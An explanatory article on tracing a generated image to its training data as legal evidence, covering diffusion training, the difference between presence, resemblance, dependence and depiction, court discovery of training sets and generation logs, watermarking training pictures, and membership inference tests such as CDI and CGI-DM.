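# Tracing a generated image to its training data as evidence

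## How image generators learn, and four claims that can be made about an output

Image generators are programs that make new pictures, usually from a written description called a prompt. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. Companies train these models on hundreds of millions or billions of existing pictures. The photographers and artists who made those pictures, and the people who appear in them, sometimes want to know which ones contributed to a particular output. The technical part of answering that question is called training-data attribution, which scores each picture in a model's training set by how much it contributed to the output.

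A score alone is usually not enough in a legal dispute. A claimant may have to prove any of four things: that a company used a photograph at all, that an output looks like the photograph, that the output would have been different without it, or that the face in the output is the claimant's own. Because of how a diffusion model learns, proof of one is often weak evidence for another.

### Training

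A diffusion model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. The training program takes a training example (one picture, usually with its caption), picks a noise level, mixes that much random noise into the picture and runs the network on the result. The network predicts the noise. Because the program generated the noise, it can compute the prediction's error exactly. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error and moves on to the next picture.

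The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the mixing rule as

$$x_t = \bar{\alpha}_t\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t^2}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture written as a list of numbers, $\epsilon$ is an equally long list of random numbers drawn with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the share of the picture's variance that remains at noise level $t$. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.36, and the noise draw is −1. The pixel is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$ and the noise by $\sqrt{1 - 0.36} = 0.8$, so the noised pixel is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.5. If the network predicts noise of −0.8, it is off by 0.2 and the squared error is 0.04.

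Training tries to make that squared error small on average, over whole pictures and the whole training set. Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, write the quantity for captioned pictures in essentially this form:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over training examples, noise levels and random draws of noise.
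- $w_t$ is a weighting that makes errors at some noise levels count for more than others. The simplest version sets it to 1 everywhere.
- $\epsilon$ is the noise that the program actually added.
- $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ is the network's prediction, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x_t$ for the noised picture, $t$ for the noise level and $c$ for the caption after a text encoder has turned it into numbers.
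- $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ means: square the differences number by number and add them up.

This formula does not record which picture caused which adjustment. Each example moves the weights a little, and later examples move the same weights again. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, call the result causal entanglement, meaning that in an ordinary model the only way to remove one picture's effect completely is to retrain from scratch without it.

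Many newer generators work on a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels. Some use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction between noise and picture, whereas older models predict the noise. Tracing an output is the same problem for flow-matching models as for the older ones.

### From prompt and seed to finished picture

Generation runs the process in the other direction.

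1. The system prepares the prompt. Often a language model first rewrites it in more detail, which the Microsoft Lens Team (2026), in *Lens*, describe as standard practice. A text encoder then turns the words into the numbers $c$.
2. The seed, a number chosen by the user or the system, fixes the random noise $x_T$ from which the picture will emerge.
3. The network predicts the noise in the current picture, given the noise level and $c$.
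4. The sampler subtracts part of the predicted noise, leaving a slightly cleaner picture.
5. The system repeats the prediction and the subtraction until no noise is left.
6. If the model works on compressed pictures, a decoder expands the result into pixels.

In the original method each subtraction follows the rule

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\alpha_t}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t^2}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t^2}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

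where $\alpha_t$ is the share of the picture that survives one noising step, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of those shares up to step $t$, and $\sigma_t z$ is a small dose of fresh noise, which the seed also fixes. That method typically needs about 1,000 steps. Microsoft's Lens model uses 20, and its fast version 4.

Early steps set the layout and later ones fill in detail. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in a model trained on small photographs. For one picture of a horse, the chance that the finished image would show a horse rose steeply as the steps counted down from 650 to 500, and changed much less at other steps. The animal and the background may therefore trace back to different training pictures.

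An image generator should produce the same picture again if the model, settings, prompt and seed are the same. Any test of what would have happened without a particular training picture relies on this, because everything else has to stay the same.

### What the weights hold

Commercial training sets are very large. Adobe reported more than 1 billion images for Firefly Image Model 5 in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a disclosure that EU law requires. Black Forest Labs reported the same figure for FLUX 3 in its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), but this is the top band on the form, so the true number could be much higher. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of billions of images, about 13% of which show people, so it includes hundreds of millions of pictures of people. According to the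 *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), the model's developers started with over 10 billion images and kept nearly 5 billion, so a picture's presence in the pool a company collected does not prove that the company trained on it.

A generator's weights cannot hold copies of all its training images. Lens has 3.8 billion weights and learned from 800 million pictures, which is fewer than five weights per picture. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a stock-photograph agency sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge in the High Court of Justice found that the model "does not store training data", though the training data indirectly control much of what it does. This finding should be cited with caution. Getty did not argue that the model stored copies, so the court never had to choose between rival accounts. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s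 appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* also reports that the case was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Even with so few weights per picture, memorisation is still possible, meaning that a model can reproduce a few of its training images almost exactly.

The loss by itself rewards copying. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* shows, the best possible prediction at each step is an average over all the clean pictures that could lie under the current noise. A network that computed this average perfectly over its own training set would finish every run on a training picture, and the mathematical analyses reviewed in *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) prove this for simple or small datasets. Real generators fall short of that optimum and make new pictures. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, list the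 candidate explanations (limited capacity, the way training searches for good weights, the design of the network) and conclude that how they interact is still unclear. An expert therefore cannot tell from a model's design whether it copies, so someone has to test that model.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the two extremes, copying training pictures and generating new ones, in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They trained pairs of networks on celebrity faces, with no photograph shared between the two training sets, and then started both networks from the same noise. With 1 to 100 photographs each, the networks returned near-copies of their own training pictures. At 1,000, the outputs still resembled a training picture but had distorted regions. At 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face,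 and it no longer looked like any picture in either set. Replacing every training photograph had therefore barely changed the output.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small set of pictures, often of one person or in one style. It uses the same loss function as the original training. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights. A method called LoRA uses fewer computing resources because it keeps those weights fixed and trains only a small add-on.

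Main training and fine-tuning differ most in how often they use each picture. In the first of its two main training stages, Lens processed 3,072 pictures per round for 400,000 rounds, using each picture about one and a half times on average. A modest fine-tuning run of 2,000 rounds on twenty portraits, with one portrait per round, uses each portrait a hundred times.

How often a model sees each picture matters, as well as how many pictures it trains on. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Early in training, the two made nearly identical images from the same noise, and they diverged only later, as each began to memorise its own set. All of these networks learned from scratch on small pictures, so the thresholds will not carry over to a fine-tuned commercial model, but fewer pictures and more repetition probably still make memorisation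 more likely. An output from a model fine-tuned on twenty portraits is a far better candidate for tracing than one from its base model, and an investigator who overlooks the fine-tuning will search the wrong training set.

### Four claims about one portrait

Suppose a photographer takes a portrait of a woman, Ana Reyes, in a yellow raincoat on a pier, and posts it online. A year later someone generates a picture of a woman in a yellow raincoat on a pier. Four different claims are now possible:

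1. **Presence:** the portrait was in the training set.
2. **Resemblance:** the output closely resembles the portrait.
3. **Dependence:** the output would have been different without the portrait.
4. **Depiction:** the output depicts Ana Reyes.

Presence, meaning that a particular picture was in the training data, is a fact about the model. If a portrait was in the training data, that is true for every image the model has made, including unrelated ones such as pictures of teapots.

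An output can resemble the portrait even if the portrait was not present in the training data. The company may have had another frame from the same afternoon, or yellow raincoats on piers may be common in stock photography. Resemblance and presence can also both hold without dependence. If the model were retrained without the portrait and given the same prompt and seed, it could still produce the same woman on the same pier, because thousands of other pictures supplied the same coat, planks and grey water.

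An output can also depend on a training image without resembling it. For example, someone might fine-tune a model on twenty rainy portraits, including this one, and generate an old man in a rowing boat. Without this portrait in the training set, the light on the water would be different, but nobody comparing the portrait with the output would connect them.

An output can depict Reyes even if the portrait had no part in it. The model may have learned her face from other photographs, or the user may have uploaded a snapshot of her with the prompt, since Stable Diffusion and similar models accept an image as input. An output can also reproduce the portrait's coat, pier and pose, and depend on the portrait for all of them, but show a stranger's face under the hood.

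Only one of the four claims implies another. If leaving the portrait out of the training set changes the output, the portrait must have been in it. This inference can fail when a model is trained on images made by an older model, because a photograph that influenced the older model could affect the newer one without being in the newer one's training set. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 partly on images made by its earlier FLUX models, and Adobe also used generated images.

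Testing dependence also requires two choices. The first is the unit to remove from the training data: this portrait, every photograph of Reyes, or everything by this photographer. Removing only the portrait may not change the generated face, even if removing every photograph of her does. The second is how large a change counts as "different", because retraining alters the output slightly no matter what is removed.

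### Which method tests which claim

Each claim has its own kind of test. Some tests rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pictures and are designed to be similar for similar pictures.

| Claim | Kind of method | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Looking in the training set; if the company withholds it, membership inference, a statistical test of whether a picture was in it | Whether this output owes anything to the picture |
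| Resemblance | Searching for near matches by pixels or embeddings, then comparing by eye | Whether the model needed the picture, or had it at all |
| Dependence | Retraining without the unit, or estimating the effect with influence functions (formulas that avoid retraining) or unlearning (adjusting the model as if it had not learned the unit) | Whether anyone would recognise the picture in the output |
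| Depiction | Comparing faces, by trained examiners or software | Which photographs, if any, supplied the likeness |

The most common mistake is to assume that an output depends on a training image because the two look alike. That inference is often fair for human copyists. If a painter who has seen few pictures of a pier paints one just like yours, they probably used yours. But a model has trained on a billion pictures, and the closest match may be one of many that would have led to the same output.

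Dai and Gifford show the difference between similarity and dependence with two generated images. They built models from separately trained parts, so that they could remove every part exposed to a given artist and generate the image again from the same noise. The first model was trained on 1,336 artworks. The closest match to its output was a fifteenth-century painting, *Man in Prayer*, by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's work changed the output markedly. The second model was trained on 50,000 artworks, and the closest match was a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work left the image largely unchanged. A similarity search would have led to a painter in both cases, but only the first output depended on that painter's work.

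A training picture that resembles the output may even have pushed the generation away from it. Georgiev and colleagues estimated which training pictures pushed a generation towards its final image and which pushed it away. As the generation went on, the pictures that pushed it away looked more and more like the result. The researchers also warn against judging an attribution method by whether the pictures it ranks highest look like the output, because this hides such errors. A method judged that way may give high scores for resemblance alone, so a witness who shows a court a row of high-scoring lookalikes may not have shown that the output depended on them.

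When a prompt names Reyes and her face appears, we can reasonably infer that the model learned from some photographs of her, but not that this portrait was one of them. A high similarity score between whole pictures may come mostly from the raincoat and the pier, which would be just as similar if someone else were standing there.

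## Obtaining the model, the training images and the record of the generation

Anyone can judge resemblance from two pictures, but to test whether an output depended on a portrait, an examiner has to run the same generation again with a changed model. That requires the original model, the training data and a full record of the run, and the company behind the generator usually holds all three.

### What to ask for

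| Item | Why the examiner needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact weights, with a hash of the file | Companies update models without renaming the product, and another version turns the same seed into another picture |
| The prompt as the model received it, and any uploaded image | A language model may have rewritten the user's words, and an uploaded snapshot may explain a likeness |
| The seed, and the picture's place in its batch | Services often make several pictures from one seed, each from different noise |
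| Sampler settings: method, number of steps, picture size, and guidance (how strongly the prompt steers the result) | A change to any of them changes the picture |
| Fine-tuned add-ons, such as LoRA files, and their strength | The likeness may come from the few portraits behind an add-on |
| System prompt and filters | The service may add hidden instructions, or block some results |
| The training set with captions, after filtering | Searches and retraining tests both run on it |
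| The order of training, the number of passes and any saved intermediate weights | Retraining in a different order changes the output by itself, and some influence estimates use the intermediate weights |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, so two people with matching hashes almost certainly hold the same file.

### Regenerating the disputed picture

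Some programs for running open models write the prompt, seed and settings into the image file. Anyone can edit those notes, and social media sites often strip them out. An examiner can check them by making the picture again:

1. Run the recorded generation twice on the same machine. Any difference between the two results shows how much the system varies on its own.
2. Compare the result with the disputed file, allowing for compression, cropping or enlargement after the generation.
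3. Change one thing at a time, such as the seed, the version of the weights or an add-on. If last year's weights match the picture equally well, the examiner cannot say which version made it. If switching off an add-on removes Ana Reyes's face, the add-on's training pictures are the first place to look.

It may be impossible to reproduce the image exactly, even with a correct record. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and a different chip or a software update can change that order. The small differences can then grow from one step to the next. The same seed can also give different starting noise on a different kind of chip. An examiner should try the original hardware and software before rejecting a record, and should decide beforehand how close a match has to be.

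Because a wrong seed normally gives a visibly different picture, a close match between the regenerated image and the original is strong evidence that the record is right, though it is not evidence about the training data.

Sometimes the picture can't be regenerated, for instance because the company deleted the weights or never stored the seed. Then nobody can test directly whether the picture depended on the portrait by retraining the model without the portrait and repeating the run. The examiner can still search the training set for matches to the finished picture. If the model still exists, they can also generate several hundred new pictures from the same prompt and count how many show Reyes. That count shows what the model tends to produce from the prompt, but the disputed picture may have been unusual.

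### The company's logs

The largest dispute over such records is in California, where Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing the image service Midjourney over pictures of their characters. According to ACEDS's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026), by the lawyer Kelly Twigger, Midjourney stores each exchange with a user as a "job". Two court orders set out which jobs it must hand over, one covering public generations and the other private ones. Each job comes with more than twenty fields, including the identifier of any parent job. The parent matters for tracing because a picture may be a variation on an earlier one, which may have started from a photograph the user uploaded.

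Midjourney's users had made more than a billion images by October 2025, as the company put it in the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), so the parties agreed on samples. For each character or group of characters, Midjourney searches its jobs by keyword and produces 385 of the results. The number comes from the standard formula for estimating a share:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384.2$$

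Here $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, $E$ is the margin of error (five percentage points), and $p$ is the share being estimated, set at one half, the worst case. When the share is small, the uncertainty is much larger relative to it. If 8 of the 385 jobs show the character, the true share is probably between 1% and 4%, which among 50 million jobs is between 500,000 and 2 million pictures.

Midjourney selects the 385 jobs by hashing each job's identifier and taking the 385 lowest hashes, so it cannot choose which ones to include. As ACEDS explains, Midjourney must also list the identifier and hash of every job the search found, so the studios can repeat the draw and notice if a job they know about is missing. Someone disputing a single picture needs that picture's job, which a sample will almost certainly miss. The order on public jobs lets the studios make reasonable requests for specific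 jobs. A similar order should name the seed, model version and sampler settings among the fields.

The claimant's own attempts to generate copies are harder to obtain. A close copy that appeared on the first try is stronger evidence about a model than one that took 500 tries. Midjourney asked for every prompt the studios had used while preparing their complaint. The studios had agreed to hand over the prompts behind the pictures in the complaint, along with the other outputs those prompts produced. On 15 June 2026 the court refused to order disclosure of the rest, which it treated as protected preparation for a lawsuit, as Tushnet (2026) recounts in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*. Tushnet, a law professor, objects that this makes it harder to find out how difficult the copies were to produce. Midjourney can still search its own logs for the studios' prompts,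 but a defendant whose model runs on the claimant's computer has no such logs.

### Public lists and legal summaries

LAION, which publishes machine-learning datasets, is the main public source that lists individual images. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025) describes LAION-400M and LAION-5B as lists of web addresses and metadata for 400 million and 5.85 billion images. The lists don't include the images themselves. Links go dead, and a website owner can put a different picture at the same address. LAION also withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after researchers found links to suspected child abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version in 2024, so an examiner needs the version of the list that the company downloaded.

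If LAION-5B correctly lists Reyes's portrait, a company that downloaded the whole set probably had the portrait, but may have filtered it out before training.

Disclosure laws require much less detail. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. Providers must name large public datasets, give the size of the data in broad ranges, and list the web domains they took the most material from (for larger companies, the top 10%), but they do not have to list individual images. A photographer who finds their website on the list has good reason to ask for more, but its absence is little evidence that the site wasn't used, since a small site could easily fall below the cut.

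California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets, but not a list of the images. The summary must cover such things as the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of items, and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. It can confirm that a company used a particular dataset, but the examiner must still search that dataset for the relevant images.

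### Training data by court order

A court can order a company to hand over its training images, but what a claimant gets depends heavily on what they have alleged. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists asked for every dataset that Midjourney had used. Midjourney replied that the data ran to petabytes, and equated each petabyte to 500 billion pages of text (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *After Disney sues Midjourney, Sarah Andersen seeks all datasets used by Midjourney*, 2025). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused the request in June 2025, mainly because the artists' copyright claims against Midjourney concerned only the LAION datasets. It left them free to ask again if they could show why the content of the other data mattered to Midjourney's fair use defence. In January 2026, the artists asked to amend their complaint.

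Winning access is only the start. The *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) from the same lawsuit describes what three companies delivered:

- **Midjourney** sent hard drives and gave access through Google's cloud.
- **Runway** sent more than 60 terabytes of LAION-5B data on hard drives. That is only about 10 kilobytes for each of the 5.85 billion listed images, so Runway probably kept just some of them, or shrank them.
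- **Stability AI** gave access to about 100 terabytes in Amazon's cloud, in more than 260,000 files. The artists complain that it came with no manifest (a list of the contents) and nothing to connect the files to particular models. Stability answers that it produced the data as it normally keeps them, and disputes that the artists' existing requests cover such a guide.

Stability's files average nearly 400 megabytes, so many of them are probably archives that each hold thousands of pictures. An examiner could unpack them all, find Reyes's portrait, and still not know which model had trained on it, so the discovery would not prove even presence, the simplest of the four claims.

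Courts also weigh the burden on the company. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about text models, the judge ordered disclosure about the datasets used in fine-tuning but found that producing the raw data would be too burdensome, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). The filtered data are more useful for tracing anyway, because the model learned from them.

Where claimants can inspect the data also matters. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another case about text, they had to view the datasets at the company, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World notes. That may be enough to look up one file, but searching billions of pictures for near matches takes substantial computing power where the data is stored. At 1,000 pictures a second, a single chip would need about 58 days to compute embeddings for 5 billion pictures.

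### The Midjourney data order

The studios have obtained far more from Midjourney than the artists did. In the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* they alleged that Midjourney had copied their works for training, without tying the claim to a named dataset. On 29 September 2026 Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved a protocol for handing over the data, which PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) summarises as follows:

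- Midjourney must identify every place where it stores the images and video used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model, and confirm in writing that nothing is stored elsewhere.
- It must copy all of those data into Google cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control and Midjourney cannot enter. The copy includes captions, metadata and any embeddings that Midjourney has kept.
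- It must supply a manifest.
- A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney left nothing out, and the studios can question that person under oath.
- The two sides share the costs of transfer and storage.

The manifest and the sworn declaration address the artists' complaint about Stability. They also give a negative result some value as evidence. If a search of the full copy finds no trace of a picture, the studios can question a witness about whether the copy was complete. Without that witness, a failed search might only mean that the company had withheld something.

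The order has limited value as a precedent because both sides agreed to it, so it does not show what a judge would impose on a company that refused. PayAuthors reports that compliance satisfies Midjourney's duty to produce the datasets, which leaves the studios little room to ask for more data later. The reported terms do not cover the weights or the order of training, and an expert would need both to retrain a model without one studio's pictures. A witness should cite the order itself (Docket 212) rather than a summary, because the exact wording will matter in any argument over completeness.

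### Records and marks made before training

Much of this trouble comes from reconstructing records years later. A developer could instead write a manifest during training, with one line per picture giving its source, caption, hash, download date and the training runs that used it. An ordinary hash finds only identical files, and a resized copy of Reyes's portrait would have a different hash, so the manifest should also hold an embedding of each picture.

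A more ambitious idea is to mark the training pictures so that outputs carry the mark. Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues, in *ProMark*, sort a training set into groups, such as one per artist, and give each group its own string of 160 ones and zeros. An existing watermarking program turns the string into a faint pattern $W$, which they add to every picture $X$ in the group:

$$X_W = X + m\,W$$

The researchers set the strength $m$ to 30% as a compromise, because the pattern leaves visible flaws at full strength. During training, a decoder predicts the string from the model's cleaned-up picture, and the loss function penalises wrong digits as well as wrong noise predictions. To trace a new output, the decoder reads its 160 digits and picks the group whose string matches the most of them.

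The table compares ProMark at 30% strength with the best of five similarity methods on each dataset.

| Pictures tested | Groups | ProMark correct | Best similarity method correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Stock near-duplicates | 100 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 10 | 95.1% | 87.4% |
| Paintings by artist | 23 | 97.5% | 77.6% |
| Paintings by style | 28 | 98.1% | 60.8% |
| Objects (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 83.1% | 62.8% |
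| Newly generated objects (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 87.3% | 50.2% |

The last row is closest to a real dispute because it uses entirely new pictures, generated with the object's name as the prompt. About one attribution in eight was wrong. In the other tests, the researchers added a group's mark to a real picture, blurred it with a random amount of noise and had the model clean it up. When the noise was light, much of the mark would have survived anyway. With 65,536 groups of 24 stock images each, accuracy on this easier kind of test was 82%.

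Asnani and colleagues call this causal attribution, a stronger claim than their experiments support. They trained the model to put the lizard group's mark on pictures of lizards, but did not retrain it without that group to see whether the outputs changed. A mark also identifies only a group, and the smallest groups they tried had 10 pictures, so the results don't show whether the method can trace an output to a single portrait. And because the method always picks the closest group, it will pick one even when none of the groups influenced the output. A court would want a minimum score, bearing in mind that random digits would match about 80 of the 160.

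Photographers cannot use ProMark on their own, because the developer has to build it into training. When the researchers removed the training penalty for wrong digits, accuracy fell from 100% to 2%.

Marking training pictures cannot help with models that already exist. They were trained on unmarked pictures, so their outputs contain no mark for the decoder to detect. A developer can add marks to an existing model by fine-tuning it on marked pictures, but that creates a new model, and the old model's pictures stay unmarked.

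## Testing whether an image was used when the training set is withheld

A photographer who cannot get the training set, even by court order, may still be able to test the model. Training reduces a model's error on its training pictures, so the model should predict noise added to those pictures slightly better than noise added to similar pictures it never trained on. Membership inference tests for that difference, which is evidence only that a picture was in the training set.

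### From a denoising error to a verdict

Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024), in *CDI*, describe the basic test along with several refinements. Applied to Ana Reyes's portrait, it would go like this:

1. The examiner mixes random noise into the portrait at a fixed level and runs the model to predict that noise. Level 100 out of 1,000 separates used from unused pictures best. Below about 50 the task is too easy, and above about 300 too hard.
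2. The examiner computes the squared error, repeats the measurement with five different draws of noise, and takes the average.
3. The examiner does the same for, say, 1,000 pictures that the model cannot have trained on.
4. The examiner sets a threshold. To accept a false positive rate of 1%, they choose the error that only 10 of the 1,000 unused pictures fall below.
5. If the portrait's error is below the threshold, the test is positive.

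The false positive rate is the share of unused pictures that the test flags. The true positive rate is the share of used pictures that it flags, and researchers can measure it only on a model whose training set they know. The test needs comparison pictures because the raw error is weak evidence by itself. A portrait against a blank sky, for example, is easy to denoise whether or not the model trained on it.

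### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a photographer has 10,000 pictures online and a company trained on 1,000 of them. Two tests have the same average accuracy on equal numbers of used and unused pictures:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Used pictures flagged | 60% | 20% |
| Unused pictures flagged | 40% | 0.1% |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Correct flags among the 10,000 | 600 | 200 |
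| False flags among the 10,000 | 3,600 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 96% |

Test B misses most of the used pictures, but a court could give some weight to its positives. Test A's positives are mostly wrong. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, criticized the field as a whole for high false alarm rates, which make a test impractical because most candidate pictures were never used. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, proposed judging tests by their true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, and found that most earlier tests did poorly by that standard.

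Showing that a test has such a low false positive rate takes many pictures that were not used in training. If the test flags none of 300 such pictures, its true rate could still be as high as 1%.

### Single pictures under realistic conditions

*Data Forensics in Diffusion Models* (2023) reported a true positive rate above 24% at a 1% false positive rate on Stable Diffusion. Such figures can depend heavily on the comparison pictures, as Liang and You (2024) showed in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*. They ran two established tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using pictures from its LAION training data as the used ones. When the unused pictures came from COCO, a separate collection of everyday scenes, the tests identified 29% and 31% of the used pictures at a 1% false positive rate. When the unused pictures also came from LAION, both tests identified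 1.3%, hardly better than chance.

The membership tests had mostly been distinguishing LAION pictures from COCO pictures. Liang and You confirmed this with a classifier that looked only at the pictures and never ran the model. On the LAION and COCO pictures, it flagged 90% of those used in training and 12% of those not used. An expert who reports a membership test should run such a blind classifier on the same pictures. If the classifier does as well as the test, the test result is not evidence about the model.

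The same study also examined classifiers trained on the model's internal signals. These were perfect on the pictures used to build them, but on new pictures from three realistic set-ups they wrongly flagged between 10% and 43% of the unused ones as training images. The threshold therefore has to be set on one group of pictures and checked on another.

Newer tests do better, but not well enough to rely on for a single picture. The test in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only the finished pictures that a public service returns. It rewords the suspect picture's caption in small ways, generates pictures from each rewording and measures how close they come to the original. The idea is that a model trained on the picture will keep producing something like it. On four versions of Stable Diffusion,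 the test caught 14% to 18% of used pictures at a 5% false positive rate, so a flag is only about three to four times as common among used pictures as among unused ones.

Qi and colleagues also report success on closed models from OpenAI and Google, but they had no access to the companies' training data. They treated LAION pictures as used and Flickr uploads made after 1 January 2025 as unused. They filtered the two groups to look alike, but no one outside the companies can check whether the pictures were labelled correctly. Do and Alabi (2026) report in *DIME* up to three times the true positive rate of earlier tests at a 1% false positive rate, on datasets such as CelebA and ImageNet, which are far smaller than the training sets of commercial generators.

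### Pooling a collection: CDI

Most photographers and artists have many pictures online, and averaging across hundreds of them may reveal a signal too weak to detect in one. Copyrighted Data Identification (CDI) is the main test of this kind for diffusion models. The owner supplies a set P of published pictures and a set U of unpublished ones from the same source. A neutral third party then runs the test in four stages.

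**Preparation.** The examiner divides both sets into five parts, and in each round keeps one part back for testing.

**Features.** For every picture the examiner computes scores from four existing tests and three new measurements:

- *Gradient masking* replaces the 20% of the noised picture's values that most affect the model's error with fresh noise, and measures how well the model restores them.
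- *Multiple loss* records the denoising error at ten noise levels instead of one.
- *Noise optimisation* adjusts the noised picture to make the model's error as small as possible, then records the remaining error and the size of the adjustment.

A simple statistical model (logistic regression) learns from four of the five parts how to combine these features into one score, then scores the pictures in the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every picture a score from a model that did not learn from it.

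**Testing.** A one-sided Welch's t-test checks whether the published pictures score higher on average:

$$t = \frac{\bar{s}_P - \bar{s}_U}{\sqrt{v_P/n_P + v_U/n_U}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average score in each set, $v$ the variance of the scores and $n$ the number of pictures. Suppose the averages are 0.52 and 0.50 and both variances are 0.04. With 100 pictures in each set, $t$ is 0.7, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 24% of the time. This percentage is the p-value, and CDI reports a positive when it is below 1%. With 2,000 pictures in each set, $t$ is 3.2 and the p-value falls to about 0.08%.

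The paper calls this a confidence of more than 99%. This means that if the company had used none of the pictures, and the two sets were otherwise alike, a gap this large would appear less than once in a hundred tests. A court could easily misread the figure as a 99% probability that the company used the pictures.

The number of pictures needed depends on the model:

| Training data | Training pictures | Times each picture was used, roughly | Pictures needed in P |
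|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (three models) | 83,000 | 3,000 | 70 to 300 |
| ImageNet (five models) | 1.2 million | 80 to 400 | 1,000 to 6,000 |

The third column is calculated from the batch sizes and training steps that Dubiński and colleagues list. The often-quoted minimum of 70 pictures comes from a small model that had trained on every picture about 3,000 times. Lens used each picture only about one and a half times in its first main training stage. CDI needed more pictures when the training set was larger and when training was shorter, so a commercial model may require far more than 6,000, if CDI works on such a model at all.

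The owner can use fewer unpublished pictures than published ones, but the test then needs more published pictures. With one unpublished picture for every ten published, the test on the COCO model needed 300 published pictures instead of 70. The examiner needs more access than a public service gives. The test requires at least the model's noise predictions at chosen noise levels, and using the full set of features also requires its weights.

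CDI often still works when the company used only part of the collection. A positive result therefore means the model probably trained on some of the pictures, but it doesn't show which ones.

A p-value above 1% is inconclusive. The company may not have used the pictures, or the set may have been too small. With 100 pictures, CDI detected use in only 8% to 29% of trials on the ImageNet models, so most owners with a valid complaint would have received an inconclusive result. One caption in the CDI paper treats the model as independent of the pictures after such a result, but an expert should not repeat that claim. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) correctly states that a negative result from a membership test does not prove that an example was excluded from training.

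Dubiński and colleagues also tested sets in which both P and U were unused. The p-values averaged about 0.4, far above the cutoff. This is reassuring, but the average doesn't show how often a single trial fell below 1%, which would wrongly implicate a company. The comparison pictures also came from the datasets' own test sets, so they matched P much more closely than an artist's unpublished work is likely to.

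### Fine-tuned models: CGI-DM

Fine-tuning repeats a few pictures many times and leaves a stronger trace. Wu, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *CGI-DM*, exploit this by comparing a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. They delete half of the suspect picture, in blocks, and then alter what remains, step by step, to increase

$$\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

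where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the base model and $\theta'$ for those of the fine-tuned one. The quantity grows as the fine-tuned model's noise predictions become better than the base model's. If the fine-tuning set included the picture, the missing parts tend to reappear. The examiner then measures how similar the recovered picture is to the original, and a court can look at the two side by side.

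The researchers took 20 paintings by each of 20 artists and fine-tuned on half of each artist's work. With the better of two similarity measures, CGI-DM distinguished the paintings used for fine-tuning from the rest with 95% accuracy on models fine-tuned with DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a subject or style from a few pictures. Its accuracy was 80% for LoRA add-ons. The best alternative reached 86% to 90% for DreamBooth and 73% for LoRA.

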